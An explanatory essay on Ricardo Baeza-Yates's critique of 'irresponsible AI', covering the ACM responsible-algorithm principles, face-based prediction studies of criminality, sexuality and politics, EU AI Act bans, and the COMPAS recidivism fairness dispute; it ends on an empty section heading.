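# Ricardo Baeza-Yates on "irresponsible AI": pseudoscience, discrimination and human limits

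## What Baeza-Yates means by irresponsible AI, and the principles he judges it by

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist who became known for his work on web search and has spent the past decade studying the harm that software can do. He uses "irresponsible AI" to mean uses of artificial intelligence that hurt people or the environment, or that lack a scientific or legal basis. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that an identifiable institution is accountable for its effects. Since about 2021 he has given a recurring talk on irresponsible uses, which he judges by principles he helped write for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals.

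Most of the software Baeza-Yates criticises relies on machine learning. A program extracts statistical patterns from past cases to build a model, which is then applied to new cases, for instance to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. He prefers the wider term "algorithmic system", which covers any software that makes or recommends decisions, whether or not it uses AI, because an ordinary accounting program can ruin people too, as the British Post Office's did.

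He earned his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989 and later co-wrote *Modern Information Retrieval*, a standard textbook on search. UPF (2026), the Barcelona university where he teaches part-time, credits him with the Shift-Or algorithm for finding patterns in text. According to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, he was vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs from 2006 to 2016 and director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI from January 2021 to March 2025. In 2024 he became the first computer scientist to win Chile's national prize for applied sciences, according to Northeastern University.

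His posts since then are easy to get wrong because they have changed often. In May 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced his appointment as head of its new AI institute (*Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute*, 2025). He left on 31 August, so any description of him as its director applies only to those three months. The centre cited "unfulfilled mutual expectations" in a notice that AIwire published as *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). Since September 2025 he has held a part-time chair at KTH in Stockholm. By April 2026 he was also search chief scientist at You.com, a San Francisco company, and he gave that title again in July. In September the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio called him chief scientific officer of Theodora AI, a startup he co-founded to reduce bias in technology, and did not mention You.com (the interview is in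 Grupo de Diarios América's *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*). He could hold both posts, so the omission is weak evidence that he has left You.com. His slides still carry the Northeastern institute's name, but he is now only a visiting professor at the university, as TU Wien DIGHUM's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates* shows.

### From five items to ten

In his May 2021 lecture *Ethics in AI*, Baeza-Yates named five "current ethical issues". By February 2026, in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, he had nine under the heading "Irresponsible AI", and that July, in *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, he had ten. He rarely defines them formally, so some of the definitions below rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words.

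| Item in July 2026 | What it covers | When it joined the list |
|---|---|---|
| Automated discrimination | Software that treats some groups worse than others | 2021 |
| Pseudoscience | Predictions with no scientific basis, such as character from a face | 2021, as "physiognomy based on facial biometrics" |
| Unfair ecommerce | Shopping sites that steer buyers to what is already popular | 2021, as "unfair digital commerce" |
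| Environmental impact | The energy and carbon cost of training and running models | 2021, as "expensive and doubtful use of computing resources" |
| Human incompetence | Builders' mistakes over data, goals and tests | 2021, as "models stupidity" |
| Copyright issues | Use of other people's work without permission | By February 2026 |
| More disinformation | Cheap fake text, images and video | By February 2026 |
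| Mental health | Harm to people who confide in chatbots | By February 2026 |
| Cognitive loss | Skills, such as writing, that fade when people hand them over | By February 2026 |
| Work abuse and replacement | Worse conditions for workers, and jobs lost to AI | July 2026 |

Baeza-Yates renamed the category "models stupidity" to shift the blame from the models to the people who make them. *An Introduction to Responsible AI* (2023) had partly made this shift, referring to the "stupidity of the models themselves due to human incompetence". He has also extended the pseudoscience category beyond inferences from faces to include predicting one person's conduct from data about other people.

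Unfair ecommerce is the least familiar of Baeza-Yates's examples of irresponsible AI. Suppose a shop has a thousand products that match a search and shows three. Buyers can click only on those three, so the software learns from the clicks that these are what buyers want and shows them again. Sellers of the other 997 never get a chance to find out whether buyers want their products. Baeza-Yates proposes that the shop show more unproven products, which loses money at first but is the only way to find out what people would have bought.

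Baeza-Yates complained to El Mercurio in September 2026 that the jobs now disappearing are mostly the easiest to get and the ones people take straight after university. He said that someone who can't be an apprentice will not become a master.

The list is more a set of complaints than a classification. Discrimination is a harm, incompetence is a cause of harm, and pseudoscience is a flaw in the reasons for building a system, so one system can easily fall under all three.

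To show how common such cases are, Baeza-Yates cites the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In July 2026 he put its total at more than 16,000 incidents, with over 600 new ones a month. In a 2024 talk to developers, when the total was near 10,000, he explained that the OECD uses AI to classify news stories, so the monitor covers only cases "that get to the news" (the transcript is PyCon DE's *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*). He infers that there are many more. He is probably right, since people whom a program turns down for a loan seldom learn why. But the reliance on news also makes the exponential growth he saw in the graph less certain, because if journalists write more about AI each year, the count will rise even if the harm does not.

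### The quarrel over "ethical" and "trustworthy"

Baeza-Yates has objected to the field's vocabulary for as long as he has objected to its products. He argues that "ethical AI" wrongly implies that machines have moral agency, the capacity to make value judgements and act on them. He thinks "trustworthy AI", the European Union's preferred phrase, is worse, because builders know their systems sometimes fail and shift the burden onto users by asking for trust. He imagines a salesman a hundred years ago offering tickets for "trustworthy aviation". The word should have worried buyers, because something that works doesn't need to be called trustworthy.

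He put the point more strongly to the interviewer Roberto Zicari, saying that we cannot trust a system unless its output is correct 100% of the time. In Zicari's *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (2022), he advised looking less at how often a system works and more at its false positives (people it wrongly flags) and false negatives (people it wrongly fails to flag). The advice is good, but his claim about trust is too strong. People trust doctors, bridges and airliners despite occasional failures, and this is reasonable when they know how rare the failures are. In the ACM principles, he and his co-authors made a more careful claim that most advocates of trustworthy AI could accept. They wrote that designers should supply enough evidence of reliability for responsible use, instead of asking users to trust a system without it.

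Baeza-Yates concedes that responsibility is also a human trait, but he notes that the law has already extended it to institutions. He uses the word in that sense, to mean that some institution should be responsible for bad uses of AI.

The reply works as a defence of his own term, because "responsible" points an injured person to a company or ministry that can owe damages. He also told Zicari that his team identifies the people "with real executive power" who are accountable when a system goes wrong, which makes it harder for a firm to shield them behind its name. The reply is a weaker argument against the rival terms. If "responsible AI" may mean AI for which an institution is responsible, then "ethical AI" may mean AI that people built and use ethically. He nearly grants this in the 2023 article, where he allows that both "ethical" and "trustworthy" can apply to the human element in the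 process. That leaves a sensible practical preference for a word that directs attention to whoever must answer for the damage. But using the word doesn't make anyone accept responsibility, and he observes in the same article that no company is going to admit that its AI is irresponsible.

### The ACM principles

Baeza-Yates and Matthews's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022) is the fullest account of his standards. The six-page text, dated 18 October, lists nine principles. Baeza-Yates and Jeanna Matthews were the lead authors, and ACM (2022) released it as the joint work of its American and European policy committees.

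The first principle is legitimacy and competency, which Baeza-Yates calls "my principle". Designers should have "the management competence and explicit authorization to build and deploy such systems". They also need expertise in the field of application, a scientific basis for the intended use, and acceptance as "socially legitimate" by the people the system affects. Legal and ethical assessments must confirm that the risks are proportional to the problem. In a footnote, the authors rule out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from facial images.

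This principle combines two questions. Legitimacy concerns whether a system should exist at all, which depends on whether it has a lawful and ethical purpose, a scientific basis, and benefits that outweigh its harms. Competence concerns whether its builders have the technical skill, knowledge of the subject and authority to act. The wording blurs the two because, read literally, it requires the designers to be socially legitimate. In his talks, Baeza-Yates applies "legitimate" to the system, which makes better sense.

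The other eight principles deal mostly with how to build and run a system that has passed this test:

- Minimizing harm: organisations routinely assess whether their systems could do harm, discriminatory harm above all, and where possible train them on measures of actual performance, because past decisions may themselves have been discriminatory.
- Security and privacy: builders protect the system against malicious parties at every phase.
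- Transparency: developers document their choice of data and models, and make the system report its confidence in each output so that people can step in when confidence is low.
- Interpretability and explainability: managers can account for the general procedure and for the particular decision, and do not pass off a later rationalisation as an explanation.
- Maintainability: engineers keep test results and a log of errors, and retrain or replace a model when the world has changed around it.
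- Contestability and auditability: people can challenge a result and seek redress, and managers keep the records that an auditor would need.
- Accountability and responsibility: an organisation answers for what its algorithms decide, even if it cannot explain in detail how they got there.
- Limiting environmental impacts: the system reports estimates of its carbon emissions, and engineers keep those reasonable for the accuracy that the task requires.

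An earlier ACM list had no equivalent of the first principle. The American committee issued seven principles in January 2017, in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), and re-released them later that year with its European counterpart, as ACM SIGAI (2017) reported. Communications of the ACM listed them as awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (where the data came from), auditability, and validation and testing. The committee had titled the document a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability, yet, as Baeza-Yates often points out, transparency was not on the list. The criticism is fair, although explanation, provenance and auditability cover much of what transparency would. The list also left out the environment. A more serious gap is that a builder could have mostly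 satisfied all seven principles without asking whether the system should exist.

Baeza-Yates arranges the 2022 principles by stage of a system's life. Legitimacy and competence apply at the idea stage, when the organisation weighs dangers against benefits. Security, interpretability, maintainability and environmental limits apply while engineers design and operate the system. The engineers also test it, try it in a closed environment and monitor the incoming data for drift. When the system fails, people contest the result and an outsider audits it. When it does real harm, accountability applies, possibly in court. This arrangement makes a good checklist, but it simplifies the statement, which says that every principle after the first should be addressed in every phase. An audit after a failure, for example, needs records that the organisation kept beforehand.

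In June 2023, ACM added four principles for generative AI, which produces text and images. They cover limits and guidance on deployment and use, ownership, personal data control, and correctability (a way to correct errors). The nine older principles still applied, with "heightened" security and privacy.

### Where he draws the line

The statement Baeza-Yates co-wrote requires only that risk be proportional, but he is stricter in his talks. In 2024 he told developers that they shouldn't build a system unless they could show that its benefits were much greater than its dangers, even if they lost money by not building it. He compared this standard to the one for vaccines. For systems that may harm people, he has suggested an approval process like the US Food and Drug Administration's, with a three-phase study on real people.

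Baeza-Yates says it is less clear how to weigh benefits against harms. He accepts that automated cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do. But some of the dead will be people who were in no danger before, perhaps a child or an old person, and he does not claim to know how to balance their deaths against the lives saved. His test is easy to apply when a system has almost no benefit, but it helps much less when the benefits are large and the people who benefit are not the people harmed.

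Another of Baeza-Yates's rules is "Never audit an illegitimate system." An auditor might check a program that claims to spot criminals by their faces and find that it errs equally often for men and women. The vendor could then advertise a clean audit of a product that should not be on sale. For this reason, Baeza-Yates wants every audit to begin with legitimacy. But outsiders often can't judge legitimacy until they have looked inside the system. He says nobody knows how much AI was in the Dutch system that falsely accused families of benefit fraud, because nobody outside has seen the code. The rule is sound if it means examining a system's purpose and scientific basis before its performance, but it would do damage if it were used to keep investigators out.

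He also dislikes the phrase "human in the loop", the usual name for a process in which a person supervises or corrects a machine. He would rather have humans in charge and the computers in the loop. The difference is who makes the decision. A clerk who approves a machine's recommendations all day is in the loop but may have no real power to refuse one. Baeza-Yates used the older phrase himself early in the 2021 lecture, when he described his institute's work as "AI with human in the loop", but he recommended the reverse near the end.

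### The French school cameras

Baeza-Yates illustrates authority, consent and proportionality with a French case. As he told it in 2024, two high schools decided at the end of 2019 to install security cameras, some parents sued, and the court ruled against the schools on three grounds. First, the decision was the mayor's, not the school heads'. Second, cameras in a public space require informed consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that consent is impossible to obtain. Third, the cameras were out of proportion to the problem, because the schools could have put a guard at the door.

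The judgment, Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), is different in most of its details. The regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, not the schools, made the decision in December 2018, when it voted to launch an experiment with the technology company Cisco at one school in Marseille and another in Nice. Facial recognition gates were to identify pupils at the entrance, and software was to follow the movements of pupils and visitors. A digital rights group, a human rights league and a federation of parents' councils won the case. The region had argued that there was nothing left to decide because it had never put the system into use, but the judges ruled anyway because the council had not withdrawn its vote.

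On authority, the judges held that the head of each school is responsible for supervising pupils, and that the region had exceeded its powers even if the schools had agreed. Baeza-Yates therefore has it backwards, since the heads held the power and no mayor was involved. The French legal term, *incompétence*, means a lack of legal power and has no bearing on skill. The case therefore supports the "explicit authorization" in ACM's first principle but does not show whether the engineers were competent.

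The region planned to rely on signed consent forms from pupils, or from parents where the pupils were minors. Pupils are under the authority of the school that hands them the form, and the judges found too few safeguards to make their agreement free and informed, though they did not rule out consent altogether.

On proportionality, the judges found that the region had neither shown nor even argued that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be insufficient. The milder alternative they had in mind therefore included ordinary cameras. Using a guard would not have been much of a change either, because staff already controlled the entrance and one stated aim of the gates was to help them. France's data protection authority had objected in October 2019 that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative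 court*.

The three headings Baeza-Yates listed on a slide in 2021, "competence, consent, proportionality", still match the court's grounds. The case also supports his view that legitimacy comes before performance, since the judges annulled the launch of a system that had never run, without asking how accurately it recognised faces. They could do so because the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, so the region had to justify the system. Baeza-Yates would put that burden on the builders of any system that may harm people, whatever data it uses.

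## Reading character from faces: the charge of pseudoscience

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring people's character from their facial features, and phrenology is the practice of inferring it from the shape of their skulls. Neither has scientific standing today, but Baeza-Yates argues that machine learning has brought them back. In *Responsible AI* (2023), the slides for a lecture in Vienna, he titled one page "Physiognomy Strikes Back" and asked whether facial biometrics (measurements of the face) were "Modern Phrenology". He uses "phrenology" loosely to mean any prediction of character from the body. Another page lists voice and face beside questions that someone might claim a machine can answer, including "Opposer?", "Homosexual?" and "Criminal?"

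### Four studies of faces and voices

Four well-known studies match those questions. Wu and Zhang released the criminality study in November 2016 and later reissued it, with a reply to their critics at the front, as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). They collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. The 1,126 photographs of non-criminals came from the web. The other 730 men were labelled "criminals", although 330 of them were only wanted suspects. (The paper's breakdown by offence adds up to 771 men, not 730.) Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of program to tell the groups apart and tested each on photographs not used to train it. The best, a neural network, classified 89.51% correctly.

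Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford published the study of sexual orientation in 2018. They used 35,326 pictures from an American dating site, all of white people. Given one picture of a gay person and one of a straight person, the program correctly picked out the gay person in 81% of the male pairs and 71% of the female pairs. With five pictures of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges did little better than chance.

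In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ordinary face recognition software turned each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, and he looked for patterns that separated conservatives from liberals. Shown a conservative and a liberal, his program told which was which 72% of the time, or 69% when the two had the same age, gender and ethnicity. People get about 55% right. Kosinski left out the dating-site users who called themselves centrists, gave another answer or didn't know, about half the total, which made the task easier than it would be with the general public.

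In *Speech2Face* (2019), Oh, Dekel and colleagues trained a neural network on YouTube clips of more than 100,000 people to produce a picture of a speaker's face from a few seconds of speech. A commercial program assigned the same gender to the picture and to the speaker's real face 94% of the time. Finer details, such as the width of the nose, matched only loosely.

Baeza-Yates's charge applies least to this last study. Oh and colleagues claim nothing about character, and they say that their method produces average-looking faces and cannot identify anyone. The bones of the face and the shape of the mouth also affect the voice, so some connection between face and voice is likely. But the system sometimes produced stereotyped faces. It gave the same Asian man different faces depending on whether he spoke English or Chinese, and it could give a boy with a high voice female features.

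### Telling two faces apart and labelling one

The results for sexual orientation and politics are the percentages of pairs of faces that the program judged correctly. The experimenter guarantees that exactly one person in each pair is gay, or conservative, so the program only has to pick the face with the higher score. An employer or police officer with a single photograph has no such guarantee and must choose a score above which to flag people. The number of mistakes then depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object more generally, in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, that such research takes something social out of its context in pursuit of precision.

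Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have some trait, and a test is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. The test flags 90 of the 100 people who have the trait and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Of the 1,080 people flagged, one in twelve has the trait.

Wu and Zhang calculated how likely a man flagged by their own program is to be a criminal. They assumed that the program flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. On those assumptions, the chance is 4.39%. They offered the figure to calm journalists who had taken the 89% at face value, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their methods.

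Even when a trait is rare, however, a program that is unreliable about most people can be right about the few it scores highest. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang (2022) imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay. Of the top ten, nine would be gay.

Kosinski and Wang also compare their program's accuracy with that of mammograms, which they put at 85%. The comparison leaves out that a woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a biopsy, which will usually show whether she has cancer. No similar test exists for criminal character, so people wrongly flagged as criminal stay under suspicion. Baeza-Yates thinks people should look at these false positives first.

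### Photo sources, eyeshadow and stereotypes

Baeza-Yates uses "pseudoscience" for three claims that he doesn't separate. He suggests that the signal is spurious, because the program is responding to grooming, pose or the source of the photograph. He also suggests that the program has merely rediscovered stereotypes, which is the caption on one of his slides. Finally, he holds that a face cannot justify a judgement about an individual. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

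The criminality study is the clearest case of a spurious signal. The criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, while most of the non-criminals' pictures came from the websites of organisations such as estate agencies and law firms. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the high accuracy reported in such studies, up to 97% in one paper, to this kind of difference between the two sets of images.

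Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which shows that the program had not just memorised the photographs. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the sources of the pictures, so the test can't show whether the program had learned to recognise criminals' faces or government portraits. They also added visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras, and the neural network still got 76.88% right, though such noise would not hide a difference in expression. The program's most useful cues lay around the mouth, and critics suspected that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. They admitted that they had not controlled for such faint expressions or for social class, and they expected accuracy to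 drop if they controlled for class.

The study of sexual orientation has a similar weakness. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans about their looks and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than their straight counterparts. Young straight men had more facial hair than young gay men and were more likely to work outdoors, which would explain their darker skin. The researchers then built a simple rule to compare with the neural network. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, it labels the one who wears eyeshadow as straight, and picks at random if both or neither do. It is right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like hair length and lipstick, raises that to 70%, compared with 71% for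 the neural network using a single picture.

Wang and Kosinski had pointed to the shape of the face, such as narrower jaws in gay men, and suggested hormones before birth as a cause. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think camera angle explains much of the difference. A selfie from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and they argue that straight men tend to hold the phone low. They inferred this from the composite faces and did not measure it, so it is the weakest part of their case. The survey is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that grooming could produce nearly all of the accuracy for women, not that the neural network used grooming or that no accuracy would remain if everyone were groomed alike.

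The same survey makes the claim about stereotypes more precise. The stereotype that straight women wear more eyeshadow is true on average, but many women don't fit it. A program that learns this pattern has learned a difference in fashion, which may then be presented as biological. In an earlier essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed such work in the long history of physiognomy. They later wrote that each era revives old prejudices with its newest methods. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* treats the studies of criminality and sexual orientation as two instances of that tradition.

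With criminality, the stereotype may enter the data through the courts. Wu and Zhang's program learned from the decisions of people who had seen the faces of the accused, although they wrote that a computer has "no biases whatsoever". If judges are more likely to convict a man who looks dangerous, the program will learn which faces look dangerous to judges. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth.

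### Kosinski's defence

Kosinski and Wang say they were testing whether software that companies and governments already used exposed people's sexual orientation, not trying to build a detector. They were "terrified" to find that it did. They felt the people at risk deserved a warning, because some countries punish gay sex with death and people can't easily hide their faces. They also list two replications by other teams with separate data. These make it hard to dismiss the result as a fluke, but a replication with similar pictures can't show whether facial features or grooming produced it.

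By July 2026 Baeza-Yates had added a complaint to his slide on physiognomy: "IRB's are not working!" An IRB, or institutional review board, decides whether a university may carry out research on people. Stanford's board approved Kosinski's work on both sexual orientation and politics. But these boards mainly weigh the risks to the people who take part, and the danger here is to people outside the studies. Examining that danger would require a different kind of review, not just stricter boards.

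Kosinski's best evidence came later, in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), which was published in a journal in 2024. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang removed most of the cues that critics had blamed. They photographed students and others at a private university in black T-shirts, clean-shaven and without jewellery or make-up, with their hair pulled back and their faces neutral. The analysis covered 591 people and adjusted their political scores for age, gender and ethnicity. The facial recognition program's predictions still correlated with those scores at r = .22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

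Critics had also doubted whether the programs' predictions came from faces. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* noted that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a picture such programs rely on. Kosinski and colleagues masked the pictures piece by piece and found that the predictions depended on the eyes, nose and mouth, and hardly at all on the hair and background. When they applied the same model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in three countries, its predictions correlated with the politicians' ideology at r = .13.

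These results are hard to explain by eyeshadow or selfie angles, but they are small. Kosinski and colleagues treat being correct on 72% of pairs, the earlier result, as equal to r = .38. By the same conversion, correlations of .22 and .13 equal about 62% and 57% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Their finding that people do as well as the program is less certain. A single human rating had almost no predictive value (r = .02). The reported correlation of .21 required 11 ratings per face and covers only 145 faces. With 13 ratings per face, it fell to .02, though on just 59 faces.

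A real signal also doesn't have to be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways a face and a political outlook could become connected. Genes or upbringing might shape both. A person's way of life might affect their skin. Or other people might treat someone according to their looks until the person comes to fit the stereotype, in which case the stereotype would have created the connection that the program detects.

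The claim that the signal is spurious holds for the criminality study and probably explains much of the result on sexual orientation, but the results from standardized photographs show that it isn't true in general. Stereotypes explain a good deal of what these programs learn, but that doesn't prove that the programs learn nothing else. The claim about individuals holds, because a correlation of .22 leaves about 95% of the variation in people's politics unexplained, and no one should treat a person as a conservative on that basis.

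Kosinski and colleagues could reply with their own observation that job interviews predict success at work about equally badly (r = .20), yet employers judge individuals by interviews every day. But an interview is at least about the job, and applicants can answer back, which they can't do when software measures their faces. That is an argument about fairness, not about whether the science is sound. "Pseudoscience" describes the criminality study well, but not the 2024 paper. Baeza-Yates would do better to rely on his legitimacy test, because it also covers a system's purpose. Someone who wants to find gay men in order to jail them fails that test however accurate the software is, and greater accuracy would increase the harm.

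### Personality scores for job applicants

Companies have been interested in selling such predictions for some time. Kosinski and colleagues cite patents from startups and Xerox. In February 2025, Doctorow (2025) drew attention to an academic version in *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities*. Marius Guenzel and three other economists had extracted personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates and found that the traits predicted pay and seniority. They suggested that employers might use the method in hiring, but warned that it raised ethical problems.

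All three of Baeza-Yates's claims apply. LinkedIn users choose their own pictures, and a well-paid manager can afford a good photographer, so the score may partly measure past success. The worry about stereotypes is more serious. Kosinski and colleagues cite research in which people's impressions of a face affect income and success at work. If employers promote people who look confident, a program can predict promotions from faces without detecting anyone's personality. An employer who then hired by the score would repeat the same prejudice and could cite the correlation to justify it. Even a sound correlation across 96,000 graduates would be weak evidence for rejecting any one applicant.

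### Emotions and the European bans

Emotion-recognition software claims to detect what someone feels now rather than what they are like. This sounds more reasonable, because faces do move when people feel things, but it is hard to infer the feeling from the movement. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. The same scowl can also go with several different feelings, so a program that detects scowls perfectly may still be wrong about who is angry.

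Newer evidence gives more support to the idea that expressions follow a pattern. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to find 16 kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and the expressions tended to occur in similar settings around the world. But the researchers compared faces with settings, such as weddings and fireworks, and did not measure what anyone felt. A pattern across millions of videos is also a poor guide to whether one pupil who looks bored is bored. AI Now Institute's *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* quotes a report by Kate Crawford and her colleagues, who called the scientific justifications for these systems "highly questionable" and linked them to physiognomy.

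Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that watches a driver for drowsiness. It also doesn't cover software that infers customers' emotions, so a call centre may track callers' moods in this way if data protection law allows it, but not its staff's.

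Another ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including some police uses. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

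The Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research. It would therefore allow Kosinski to repeat his experiments in Europe, but nobody could sell the result as a way to find conservatives or gay men. The list of forbidden inferences does not include personality, so the ban does not stop a company from scoring applicants' conscientiousness from their photographs, though the company must meet the Act's separate rules on hiring software.

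## Automated decisions about people: bail, benefits and debts

Courts and welfare offices predict people's conduct from records of their age, arrests and income, which are more relevant than facial features. Baeza-Yates's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on their criminal record and their answers to a questionnaire. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

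### A gap of two to one

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores with what defendants did over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

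A 2023 slide by Baeza-Yates summarises this as "Racial bias of 2 to 1" and adds that it was "later proven incorrect by Rudin et al." That overstates the rebuttal. The main target of Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, was a second analysis, in which ProPublica adjusted for age, criminal record and other factors and still found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. Rudin and her co-authors estimated how COMPAS scores fall with age, steeply for the young and more gently later. When they subtracted that effect, knowing a defendant's race hardly helped to predict what was left of the score. They blamed ProPublica for assuming a straight-line relation with age. (ProPublica's published table actually sorts defendants into three age bands, which is a different simplification, though it could also hide differences within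 a band.)

Rudin and colleagues argue more convincingly that age explains part of the racial gap in error rates. The median age was 27 for the county's black defendants and 33 for its white ones, so even a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags black defendants at a rate about ten percentage points higher. The gap for COMPAS is about twice as large. They suggest that other differences between the groups, such as criminal history, may explain the rest, but concede that their hypotheses "cannot be verified" because the formula is secret.

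ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting this has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the two-to-one gap is real, and the dispute is over whether it shows bias. Baeza-Yates doesn't seem to have made up his mind on this. In a talk he gave while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, he spoke of the tool's inherent racial bias, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI*.

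### Why the dispute persists

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it with another measure, precision, which is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own count, this was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. A judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend can therefore read a score of 7 in much the same way for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect test can't satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. If p is a group's base rate, the false positive rate must equal

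p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

If precision and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, only p can differ, and the false positive rate has to differ with it. Suppose that in each of two groups 60% of flags are right and the test misses 40% of reoffenders:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
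| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A court could close the gap in false positives by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants. It would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, and a flag would mean a higher risk for a black defendant than for a white one.

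I expect a critic of COMPAS to challenge the base rates, which the proof takes as given. They come from data on arrests and charges, which are only a proxy for crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is due to policing, and no adjustment to the formula will show how much. The same error affects precision.

In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica asked readers to consider the scores from the defendants' point of view, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals". Baeza-Yates gives the same advice about false positives in general, so he has more in common with ProPublica than his slide suggests.

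### Two features or 137

His complaint that COMPAS is needlessly complicated is better supported. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS "with its 137 features". Baeza-Yates's July 2026 slides list the accuracy as 67% for the formula and 65% for COMPAS, under the heading "Technical Incompetence".

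The number 137 makes the contrast look larger than it is, because it is the length of the whole questionnaire. According to Rudin and colleagues' account of the documentation, the general reoffending score uses 26 of those items and two ages. That still involves many intrusive questions, including ones about drug use, schooling and how hard someone finds it to get a decent job, for no gain in accuracy.

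Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online. Pooled, their guesses were right 67% of the time, as Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports. This looks like an argument for scrapping prediction software altogether, but it depended on the set-up. Participants learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and about half the defendants had reoffended. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under those conditions. Then they tried three other sets of cases with lower base rates, and the software won each time. For violent crime, where 11% reoffended, people without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. (A rule that nobody will reoffend also scores about 89%, so the figure flatters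 COMPAS. But the software was better at ranking people by risk, too.)

Baeza-Yates asks his audiences whether a secret algorithm is ethical and whether a public one is safe from people who would game it. The two-feature formula would be hard to game even if it were public, because people can't change their age and can't easily get rid of a conviction. Secrecy makes errors harder to challenge. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his chance of parole after someone entered wrong data in his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he couldn't see the calculation.

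### Biased algorithms and noisy judges

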